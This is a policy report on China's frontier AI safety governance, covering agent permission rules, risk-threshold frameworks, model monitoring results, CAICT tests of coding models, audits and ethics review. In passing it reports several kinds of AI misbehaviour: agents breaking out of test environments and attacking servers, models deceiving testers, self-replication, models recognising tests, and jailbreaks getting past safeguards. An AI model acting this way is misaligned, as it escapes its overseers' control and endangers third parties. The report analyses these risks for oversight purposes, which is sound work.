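It is better to set firm rules for an agent's permissions than for its model's behaviour. An inspector can establish with near certainty that a payment system rejects unapproved transfers, and this stays true when the developer replaces the model. Restricting permissions works well for agents with a narrow job, but less well for an agent like OpenClaw, which is useful because it can do almost anything on the computer.

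### Objections and answers

Chinese companies have said little against these rules in public, and several help to write the standards. Most of the doubts come from lawyers and policy experts. Geopolitechs expects agents for banks, hospitals or courts to need test records, outside evaluations and traceable actions to enter the market. A company with an excellent model but no compliance department would be at a disadvantage. The CAC responds that grading by risk allows light treatment of agents in other fields, so that agents can be both free to develop and well regulated. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and let companies concentrate on products that will be acceptable, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. His argument is stronger for a finished standard than for the Opinions, which leave companies unsure how their agents would be classified.

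There is also doubt about whether the danger justifies special rules. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider the American fear of runaway agents exaggerated, because it assumes unlimited resources and permissions. People can still cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and switch it off. The trading company's safeguards are limits of this kind, but such limits work only if someone sets them and they hold. Four months after the Opinions, TC260 published its warning about models that break out of isolated test environments, and its framework now names agents' loss of control over their behaviour as a prominent risk.

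A mandatory standard could also fix requirements too early, while agents are still changing quickly. The drafters say they will secure a baseline and leave reasonable room for innovation. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, the law lecturer who explained version 3.0 on television, says companies should match their safety measures to the specific risks they find as they innovate. That favours rules about what an agent may do, since a payment limit stays useful for longer than a list of known attacks.

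Under MIIT's notice, an app's developer must declare by electronic signature whether it consents to agents operating the app, and agents may not operate it without that consent. This protects users and developers from unauthorized actions in, for example, a banking app. It could also limit competition, because the owner of a dominant app can block a rival's agent while allowing its own. The May Opinions encourage industry rules on fair competition, but these would be voluntary.

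Thirteen companies signed their own commitments on agent safety in February 2026. 人民网 reports that 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and Douyin, launched a self-discipline pact on agents at the World Internet Conference in November. The pact covers both trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them. Its members build most of that infrastructure, so they could apply common rules well before the mandatory standard is ready, but they would also be judging their own compliance.

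## Danger thresholds written by researchers, and what measurements show

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework warns that a model may deceive its testers or help someone build a weapon, but it sets no threshold at which a developer should withhold the model. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tried to set such thresholds in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. It is meant as an example for developers, and no company has to follow it. Version 2.0 came out in July 2026. In November, Concordia and the developer Z.ai added a companion for open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026).

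### How the framework draws a line

A red line marks an outcome the drafters consider unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning a developer can look for in tests. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

To judge how close a model is to a line, the developer considers three factors together:

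- The deployment environment covers who uses the model, for what, under which rules and with what oversight.
- The threat source is whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a fault in the model's own goals.
- The enabling capability is what the model could contribute to the harm without added safeguards. "Bottleneck" abilities matter most, because the harm can hardly happen without them.

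Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software. If a security company runs it on its own network for ten employees and logs every request, misuse is unlikely. If the same model answers anyone on the internet, criminals become a realistic threat source and nobody can check each request by hand, so the public service is much more likely to need extra safeguards.

The result of this analysis puts the model in one of three zones:

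| Zone | Model that the developer hosts | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Release with standard measures | Full release, with documentation and monitoring through feedback channels |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards, and authorisation before deployment | Staged or restricted release, for example to vetted researchers |
| Red | Restrictions on development and deployment | No release until the developer has evaluated the model again |

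For a hosted model, the yellow-zone safeguards include checking users' identity, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy it. According to Zhang and colleagues, a developer following version 1.0 should predict a model's capabilities before training by extrapolating from earlier models, test the model before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.

The framework has no formula for combining the factors. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" and accept that different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model. This would make the lines hard to enforce, because developers have an incentive to judge their own products leniently. The standard for public chatbots is easier to enforce because it requires acceptable answers to 90% of the questions, which an official can check.

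### Biology, from scenario to safeguard

A small group with some training in biology, but no experience of producing pathogens, might want to make one. Version 1.0 has a red line for this, which Zhang and colleagues quote as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". In this example, the group is the threat source and the deployment environment is a chatbot open to everyone. The bottleneck is probably getting help when an experiment fails, since papers describe the standard methods but seldom explain why a particular attempt went wrong.

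The framework prescribes tests such as WMDP-Bio, which asks about knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. Models were already doing well on such tests in the third quarter of 2025, according to Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. Two models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, beat them on cloning experiments. GPT-5 was the best model at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, but it scored below the experts, with 71.5 to their 79.

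Results like these would give a developer good reason to treat its model as in the yellow zone. They do not show that the model has crossed the red line, because correcting a protocol on paper is easier than carrying it out with living cells. A better test would give some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do on a harmless laboratory task. Zhang and colleagues propose such studies among other measures, but these take far longer than a set of questions.

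The developer would then have to make the chatbot refuse dangerous requests, which most models did poorly in 2025. In one test using harmful biology questions, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the prompts, and 35% refused fewer than half. In a harder test, SOSBench-Bio, 15% refused more than 80% of the prompts, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. A developer with results like these should add filters and identity checks, test again, and withhold the model if the risk is still too high.

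The AI company can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data were much harder to make dangerous later than models patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. TC260 also recommends filtering, but filtering has the same gap, because the group could give the model a hazardous paper to read. Some protection therefore has to come from outside the AI company, for example from DNA suppliers that check customers' orders.

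### Open weights leave few safeguards in the yellow zone

Identity checks, filters and oversight of customers all require the developer to control access to the model, which it can't do once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues therefore want a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They also want the developer to attack its own model before release, by retraining it on harmful material or editing its weights, and then measure what it can do.

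That demand is sensible because safety training is easy to undo. The framework cites research in which retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the leading methods for making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Retraining a very large model takes money and skill, but one well-equipped team can do it and post the result for others to download.

Elsewhere, the companion framework is more favourable to open release. It adds a fourth factor, societal resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The same model can therefore be above the threshold in a society with weak defences and below it in one with strong defences. But anyone in the world can download open weights, so the developer would have to consider the countries least able to cope, and the framework includes no instruction to do this.

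The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a release compares with the best closed models. A release that surpasses them needs intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them needs standard tests, and one "well below" them needs only simplified evaluation and industry self-governance. Lighter testing makes sense if people can already get the same help elsewhere. However, the best Chinese models usually trail the best US ones by about seven months, and the framework does not define "well below" in months or points. A developer could therefore claim the lighter treatment for every release while its models became steadily more dangerous. The framework partly addresses this problem by warning that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases and asking developers to review the threshold periodically.

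They leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse because they find no substantial evidence that open release increases it. They promise to add it if evidence appears. However, if a popular open model turned out to resist shutdown, its developer probably could not correct every copy.

### What Shanghai AI Laboratory measured

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models against its own danger thresholds and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), in the same month as version 1.0 of its framework. The tests cover seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

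None of the recent frontier models it tested crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but certain reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached the yellow zone.

These results are more than a year old, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes the green mark for cyberattacks the most outdated of them. The laboratory had tested earlier models, so the attack does not prove that it was wrong in 2025. But it means that a developer cannot rely on a green result for long, and that each new model needs its own tests.

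In February 2026, the laboratory released version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which uses more complex cyberattack scenarios and examines how well one language model can persuade another. It also looks at "mis-evolution", in which an agent changes for the worse as it adds to its own memory and tools. An agent could therefore pass its tests and later behave differently, even if nobody has retrained the model. The laboratory also tested countermeasures.

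The update covers five areas but leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion. Biology is the most serious omission because models were doing well on laboratory tasks by late 2025. Readers have to turn to Concordia for more recent figures on biology.

### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers in China and abroad, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score. The safety score measures how well the model resists misuse or, for loss of control, how honest it is. The platform combines the two scores into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety.

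How much an index rises depends heavily on how it combines its parts. Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 for capability and refuses 90% of harmful requests, while its successor scores 80 and refuses 80%. An index that multiplies capability by the share of harmful requests the model fails to refuse would quadruple, from 4 to 16. An index that averages the same two numbers would double, from 25 to 50. These formulas are illustrations. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* does not give Concordia's own formula, so the scores on individual tests are easier to interpret than the index.

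In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index on record rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. A single high-risk model can raise this record, even if other models become safer. Results differed widely between developers. The risk index stayed low for GPT and Claude models. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, it rose early and then declined in every area except loss of control. It rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan in biology and for xAI's Grok in loss of control.

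| Test | What it measures | Result in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score up from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software flaws | Top score up from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking exercises | Top score up from 25 to 40 |
| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 ways of getting round safeguards | 40% of models above 80; 20% below 60 |
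| MASK | Honesty | Four models above 80; 30% of models below 50 |

The hacking results help explain how Concordia's alarm fits with the laboratory's green rating a few months earlier. The best model showed extensive knowledge of cyberattacks but failed most of the exercises that required it to carry one out. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models and about equally safe, so they are riskier by Concordia's measure.

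In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One likely reason is that refusals are easier to train. A developer can collect harmful requests, teach the model to decline them and see the score go up, and Chinese companies already have to do this for the content check. It is harder to write examples that teach a model not to conceal what it has done. The risk of losing control is also measured less directly. In 2025 Concordia treated dishonesty as an early warning, since a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions, but a poor honesty score does not show that a model would try to escape.

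Concordia launched the next update, version 2.0 of the platform, on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold. A rise is believable after a summer in which agents broke out of test environments, but its size is harder to trust because it came with a new version of the platform. If Concordia changed its tests or its formula, rescoring the older models would be the only way to tell how much of the increase came from the models themselves.

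Concordia helped write the framework and runs the platform that measures models against the same kinds of danger. It has since written the open-weight companion with Z.ai, one of the developers that such measurements are meant to check. Concordia has an interest in showing that its framework addresses a growing problem. That does not make its figures wrong, and many of them come from public tests that others can repeat, but its index would be more credible if an unconnected group reproduced it.

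### Which Chinese developers have a policy of their own

A framework written by researchers has little effect unless developers make similar commitments. In a frontier safety policy, a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous, explains how it will test for them and promises specific safeguards if a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, working with the US research group METR. The group's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had such policies by late 2025. None of them is Chinese, though the list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

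At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, three Chinese companies, Z.ai (then Zhipu), MiniMax and 01.AI, joined 17 others in promising to publish a policy that set thresholds for severe risks. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three had published a policy. Some foreign companies also broke the promise, as eight of the 20 signatories had not published one.

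| Developer | Steps so far |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed the Seoul pledge; co-wrote the open-weight framework in November 2026 |
| MiniMax and 01.AI | Signed the Seoul pledge |
| DeepSeek | Signed a Chinese industry pledge in 2024; reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks, but did not publish the results |
| Alibaba | Signed the 2024 industry pledge |
| ByteDance | Signed the 2024 industry pledge; set up a new safety department, as Concordia AI reported in October 2026 |
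| Moonshot AI | Took steps against the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, as Concordia AI reported in October 2026 |

None of these steps amounts to a safety policy with thresholds, and no Chinese developer appears to have published one by early December 2026. Z.ai comes closest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, noted in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risks. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai also let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But the framework Z.ai wrote with Concordia recommends measures to developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to any of them. The existence of a safety department at ByteDance is little evidence either way, since the department could write and enforce a policy or spend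 its time on content filters.

The 2024 industry pledge, which 17 companies signed, is weaker than the Seoul pledge. The signatories promised to assess models before release, attack them in tests and fix the faults they found, but not to stop at any particular level of danger. In July 2025 five more companies joined an updated version that includes assessing the abuse of AI "in frontier fields".

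Outsiders can only judge what companies disclose. A Concordia survey found that three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies, partly using a questionnaire. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not return the questionnaire, nor did xAI or the French company Mistral. DeepSeek's unpublished tests suggest that some Chinese companies do more in private than they disclose, which may reduce the danger but gives outsiders no commitment to hold them to.

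### The proposal to require safety policies

Zhang and colleagues want the state to intervene. They present safety policies as a way to prepare for AI emergencies and propose that developers add two items to the filing they already make before a public launch.

The safety policy names several dangerous capabilities that the company's current model lacks, and the safeguards the company will adopt when its models reach them. The tests cover catastrophic risks, and the drafters suggest using Shanghai AI Laboratory's. The government could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or set the thresholds itself and prescribe the safeguards.

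The main attraction of these policies is that a company decides what to do before it has a finished product and a launch date. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what should happen if a model passes a certain test. Chinese developers would have an unusual advantage in writing such policies because they trail the US frontier, so they can see which dangerous capabilities have appeared there and prepare for them. The CAC also has a stronger means of enforcement than US states do, because it can refuse to let a service launch. California's law carries a maximum penalty of $1 million, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, carries a penalty of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

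In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that it could not solve a collective problem alone. Its decision shows how hard such promises are to keep, and supports a legal requirement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that voluntary promises are too fragile and that the state should make them binding. A Chinese rule would bind all Chinese developers equally, but they could still complain that it held them back because it would not bind US companies.

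The drafters concede that safety policies work best against dangers people can foresee and measure, and that the policies depend on the quality of the tests, which models increasingly recognise as tests. A company may also comply only on paper, because delaying a product loses it money. In 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found such weaknesses in Western policies: Meta had set the trigger for its safeguards too high, and xAI did not specify what would happen after a breach.

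A company that sets the thresholds is likely to choose lenient ones, and a government may choose rigid ones that are out of date within a year. Relying on Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests would also give one institution a great deal of influence. The laboratory helped write the thresholds, and its head, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety.

The filing system is a larger obstacle, because it exempts internal use and rarely covers new versions of a model. A safety policy attached to the filing would therefore not cover an agent that escapes during an internal test, as OpenAI's did, and might not cover an update that crosses a threshold. The proposal would work much better if the duty began when a company trains a frontier model and applied again to every major new version. The CAC would then have to regulate research it has so far deliberately exempted.

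## Audits and outside testing of developers

Chinese law requires some AI companies to undergo regular audits, but only of how they handle personal information. No rule appears to require an outside audit of a frontier developer's models or safety work. Ethics experts review some research projects, and CAICT, an institute under the industry ministry, tests models.

### The audit of personal information

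The audit rules took effect on 1 May 2025 and are available in English in Hao (2025), *Administrative Measures for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits*. A company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must carry out an audit at least once every two years. The makers of the most popular chatbots almost certainly exceed that threshold. Smaller companies must also carry out audits, but according to China Justice Observer, they can choose a reasonable frequency themselves.

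For a routine audit, the company can use its own staff or hire a specialised agency. Regulators can order an outside audit in three situations:

- The company's handling of data poses serious risks, for example because it lacks basic security measures.
- It may be infringing the rights of many people.
- An incident has exposed, altered or destroyed the personal information of more than a million people, or the sensitive information of more than 100,000.

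When the regulator orders an audit, the company pays for it and submits the auditing agency's report to the regulator. The company must then correct the faults and report on the corrections within 15 working days of completing them.

Some rules protect the auditor's independence. An agency may not subcontract an audit or audit the same company more than three times in a row. Experts cited in China Daily's *China launches mandatory audits to bolster personal information protection* see this limit as a way to curb manipulation. The largest platforms must also set up an independent body, composed mainly of outsiders, to supervise their audits. However, agencies do not need a certificate to conduct audits.

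Suppose a chatbot company with 40 million users stores their conversations so that users can return to them, and later trains its next model on the same conversations. An auditor would check whether the users had consented, and whether the company had asked again when the purpose changed. The auditor would also check how long the company keeps the conversations, whether it sends any abroad, and whether parents had consented for children under 14. According to China Briefing's *New Guidelines for Personal Information Protection Audits*, a later practice guide calls for evidence such as system logs, access records and technical reports.

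This work would not show the auditor whether the model can help with a cyberattack. If a user had asked a chatbot how to grow a pathogen, the auditor would check how the company stored the question, not whether the chatbot's answer would have worked. An agent's escape from a test environment would lead the regulator to order an audit only if it also put personal information at risk. The public learns little from the audits because the measures don't require companies to publish their reports. In Hao's translation, companies must send the regulator only the reports it has ordered.

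Still, these rules are a useful precedent. They give outsiders access to a company's internal records, make the company pay for the audit, and force it to change auditors. A rule on safety audits for frontier developers could include all three requirements, but the auditors would need very different skills.

### Ethics review, including research

The ethics rules, unlike the filing system for chatbots, cover research that never reaches the public. The general ethics review measures of 2023 required an organisation to have an ethics committee if its AI research involved ethically sensitive areas. MIIT and nine other departments have since issued measures specifically for AI. They adopted these on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), and made them public in early April.

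Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes an ethics review system in which institutions are primarily responsible for reviewing themselves. A project's leader applies to the institution's own committee or to a local service centre, which can approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it. The reviewers consider fairness, privacy, human control and whether the emergency plan would work. They also look at how the developers chose their training data, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

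MIIT lists three kinds of research that also need an opinion from outside experts:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly influence behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where they could endanger safety or health

Companies owned by the central government apply to the ministry responsible for them, and other companies apply to their local authorities. A panel of experts then has 30 days to judge whether the first review followed the rules and reached a reasonable conclusion. CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development* adds that a service centre may not both review and re-evaluate the same project. After approval, the committee or centre generally has to check on these projects at least every six months, compared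 with every twelve months for others.

A frontier language model could easily count as a system that can mobilise public opinion. But Article 26 of the measures lets an organisation skip the outside expert review if its project already goes through filing, registration or approval and officials check ethics as part of that process. This saves companies from doing the same work twice, but it also means that a chatbot developer may be able to replace an outside review of its research with a filing process that mostly tests content.

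A developer whose model is only for internal use probably cannot use the exemption, because such a model has no filing. Outside experts could therefore review a model that the CAC never sees. That will depend on whether officials think a model can mobilise the public when the public cannot use it. The experts would also need to ask about weapons, hacking and AI that copies itself, but none of the three categories mentions these.

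In May 2026 MIIT began a pilot programme for AI ethics review and services in provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted it. Both are real problems, but reviewers trained on them may not recognise a dangerous result in biology.

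### What CAICT found in coding models

CAICT's test of coding models, which it ran in July 2025, is much closer to an examination of dangerous capabilities. It covered 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. Concordia AI reports these results:

| Task | What the testers tried | Result |
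|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Getting attack code without expert knowledge | Code worked in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes |
| Text to code, with advanced prompt attacks | Getting round the model's safeguards | Models refused less than 40% of the time |
| Code to code | Having a model rewrite code for a malicious purpose | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |
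| Code to text | Having a model describe or explain code | Some errors, but less potential for misuse |

CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", its best category. The average results understate what a persistent attacker could get. If each attempt had an independent 32.7% chance of producing working attack code, an attacker who tried five times would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure would vary by model and task.

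The test does not show how much damage the code could do against a defended target. For the PACEbench benchmark, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners had seven frontier models attack simulated networks of several computers. The models exploited some individual flaws, but none got past real defences such as a web application firewall, and the researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat. The attack on Hugging Face has since made that conclusion out of date, but CAICT's finding of weak safeguards is still a reason to retest newer models.

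A high-risk rating had no automatic consequences for the developer. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) points out that CAICT reported most of its results anonymously, so the rating may not have affected the developer's reputation either. A bank choosing a coding model could learn from the report that two of the 15 were high risk, but not which two. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, but CAICT could have downloaded and tested these models without permission because they were all open.

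CAICT's other results are harder to interpret. CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content 200% more often when testers tried to induce it. This means the rate tripled, but it could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. In CAICT's hallucination test, all 15 models invented information more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

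### The assessments of 2026

In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of assessments, with tests in June and July. The programme's five parts cover models, development platforms, applications, the use of AI for security, and infrastructure. Individual tests assess the safeguards of coding models, the security of AI smartphones and the automated testing of agents. One measures an "AI coding autonomy rate". If this means the share of programming that AI does by itself, it could help officials notice when AI begins to speed up its own development, a risk TC260 warned about in September.

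CAICT said it would issue certificates and publicise the results, which would be an improvement on anonymous ratings. But registration is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away. If CAICT names only the companies that earn a certificate, outsiders cannot distinguish a company that failed from one that never registered. A company may also submit a cautious older model and withhold its most capable one. CAICT could reduce these problems by testing every leading open-weight model, whether or not its developer registers, and by publishing the names of developers that declined to submit a closed model.

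Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that China's frontier AI rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. She said the rules mainly depend on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", ChinAI reports.

### What companies promised, and who checked

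The AI Safety Commitments, a Chinese industry pledge from December 2024, also contain promises that an outsider could check. The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), which works closely with CAICT, launched the pledge, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax, Baidu and Huawei signed it. The companies agreed to test their models, fund safety teams, protect data and infrastructure, research the safety of agents and robots, and allow more outside oversight.

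CAICT then asked the signatories to describe, by 15 March 2025, how they were carrying out the commitments. It asked how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate safety, according to Concordia AI. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and pointed to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

This was more follow-up than many voluntary pledges receive, but it was not an audit. The companies described their own work, and CAICT's stated purpose was to compile best practices, not to check compliance. No company-by-company account of compliance appears to have followed. The commitments also have no enforcement mechanism, so a signatory that disbanded its safety team would face no penalty under them.

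CAICT's position makes strict checks less likely. It tests the models, works with the alliance that collects the promises, and needs companies to register for its assessments. A developer that CAICT embarrassed in public could withdraw its cooperation the next year. An official mandate to test would make CAICT depend less on the companies' goodwill.

The China AI Safety & Development Association might also check developers. Universities, state-backed laboratories and research institutes, including CAICT, announced it in Paris in February 2025. It calls itself China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. According to Concordia AI, the association's domestic mandate, relationship with the government and ability to test models were all unclear when it launched.

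### How these checks compare with a full audit

A full audit of a frontier developer would need independent auditors with access to the weights of its models, including unreleased ones, and to records of how the company trained and tested each model. Someone would need the power to stop a release if the auditors found a serious danger. The main findings would have to be public, except for details that could help an attacker. The table also includes the pre-launch security assessment and filing for comparison.

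| Check | Independence | Access to weights and internal models | Records of training | Power to stop a release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information audit | Company staff, or an outside agency if regulators order one | Not part of the audit's purpose | Use of personal data only | No direct power; regulators can demand corrections | Not required |
| Ethics review | Company committee or local centre; outside experts for listed projects | Covers internal research, but no clear right to test weights | Choice of training data | Reviewers can refuse a project | No clear duty |
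| CAICT's tests | State institute with close industry ties | Open weights; otherwise what a company submits | Not a regular part | None | Mostly anonymous in 2025; named certificates planned for 2026 |
| AI Safety Commitments | Companies report on themselves | Up to each company | Up to each company | None | Voluntary |
| Assessment and filing before launch | Company or hired assessor, then the CAC | Public services only | Samples of training data | Yes, for a public service | List of accepted services, without scores |

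Different Chinese institutions already supply most of these elements. The simplest reform would be to link CAICT's tests to the CAC's filing process, so that a high-risk result would require the CAC to delay a launch until the developer had fixed the problem and passed a new test. This would not require a new agency, but the CAC would have to accept the judgment of an institute under another ministry.

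The lack of outside access to unreleased models is the larger gap, and connecting the two offices would not close it. Only the ethics rules clearly apply to research on these models, and they leave most of the review to the developer's own committee. Concordia AI's monitoring platform and foreign testers add useful evidence, but they are also limited to models they can access from outside the developer.

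### Evaluators inside the companies

China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as The Standard reported.

There is a good argument for placing evaluators inside Chinese developers. If a developer's agents broke out of an internal test and attacked another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July, Chinese officials would depend on the developer to notice and report the attack. An evaluator who worked in the building and could read the test logs might learn of it the same day. The evaluator could also examine each new version of a model, whereas developers rarely file again when they update one. The Chinese government could probably impose this more easily than the US government could, because Chinese developers already need the CAC's approval to reach the public.

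The practical objections are serious. China has many developers to cover, and the ministries with power over them lack specialists. If the CAC supplied the evaluators, they might spend most of their time on political content. Companies would worry that an evaluator could carry their trade secrets to a competitor. Foreign governments would have little reason to trust an evaluator appointed by the Chinese state who could not publish freely.

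Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, which weakens the argument somewhat. But nobody can recall the model by then, so the most valuable test is the one before release. An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation for that test, whether the model will later be open or closed.

Placing evaluators inside AI companies seems worth trying on a small scale. The government could send evaluators from a testing institute to the few companies closest to the frontier, limit their work to severe risks, and let them report directly to an office that can delay a release. The ethics rules already provide for a check every six months on the most sensitive projects. Adding tests of dangerous capabilities to these checks would be less intrusive than having a permanent evaluator, although AI can advance a lot in six months.

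### The readiness report of November 2026

Checks on developers are also weak in other countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examines how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report, as they did the conference's report a year earlier. Contributors include people from CAICT, which tests Chinese models, and from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, which build them.

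The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public documents up to 31 August 2026. They grouped the questions under 22 indicators and gave each country one of five grades, from S (the best) to D, on every indicator. Each grade requires particular arrangements, so many minor measures cannot make up for a missing law or test. The researchers treated S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". They did not calculate an overall score or rank the countries.

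Countries did best on institutions and organisation, where 51% of the grades were S or A. The share was 36% for verification and compliance, 34% for technical safety and evaluation, and 27% for accountability, which includes rules on open models and agents. Only five of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI, and six had them for reporting incidents and near misses.

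These figures are rough. A "no" means that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a secretive country may look less prepared than it is. EU law also counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, so a single law can raise the totals three times. Still, the finding that countries have created institutions faster than they have learned to test models is plausible and fits the Chinese case well.

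In its review of national practices, the World Internet Conference credits China with targeted rules on generative AI, labels, human-like services and agents. Under the grading criteria, China could do well on some indicators for reasons that have little to do with frontier risk. For example, a country can earn an A for controlling deployment if it requires filing or approval, has a procedure for suspending a system, and has suspended or restricted one since 2024. China appears to meet all three conditions through its chatbot rules and its removal of unfiled products, so it could earn an A without ever having tested whether a model helps with making a biological weapon.

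The proposals are more demanding than the grades. The researchers recommend three levels of verification: reviewing a company's commitments and records, testing how its models behave, and using technical methods such as audits that protect confidential data. They want the records to include the assessor's name, the scope of the tests, the remaining risks and a date for the next review, and they want new tests after every major update. CAICT could adopt much of this in its next round of assessments, starting by including the names of the models.

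## The general AI law that China has not passed

The World Internet Conference's researchers want models retested after every major update, but no Chinese rule clearly requires this for a model that stays inside the company that developed it. A general AI law could require these tests, assign an office to enforce the requirement and set the penalties. The government planned such a law in 2023. No official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

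### From a listed bill to a subject of study

Most Chinese bills start in a ministry. The State Council, China's cabinet, then sends the draft to the National People's Congress, the legislature, whose permanent body, the Standing Committee, debates it and votes. The State Council and the Standing Committee each publish a legislative plan every year, and a bill's place in the two plans shows roughly how close it is to becoming law.

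| Plan | Place of an AI law |
|---|---|
| State Council, June 2023 | Among the bills in preparation |
| Legislature's five-year plan, September 2023 | Not among the 130 projects; a general clause mentions AI's "healthy development" |
| State Council, 2024 | Still among the bills in preparation |
| State Council and legislature, 2025 | No AI bill; a general aim to legislate for AI's sound development |
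| State Council, May 2026 | No AI bill; the preface promises faster "comprehensive legislation" |
| Legislature, May 2026 | Not among the 34 bills; a topic for research and drafting |

The draft law never got beyond the list of bills in preparation. It first appeared in the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), but three months later the legislature left it out of its five-year plan. According to NPC Observer (2023), a site that follows the legislature, these plans aren't binding but need the Party leadership's approval, so the omission was an early sign that the law was not urgent.

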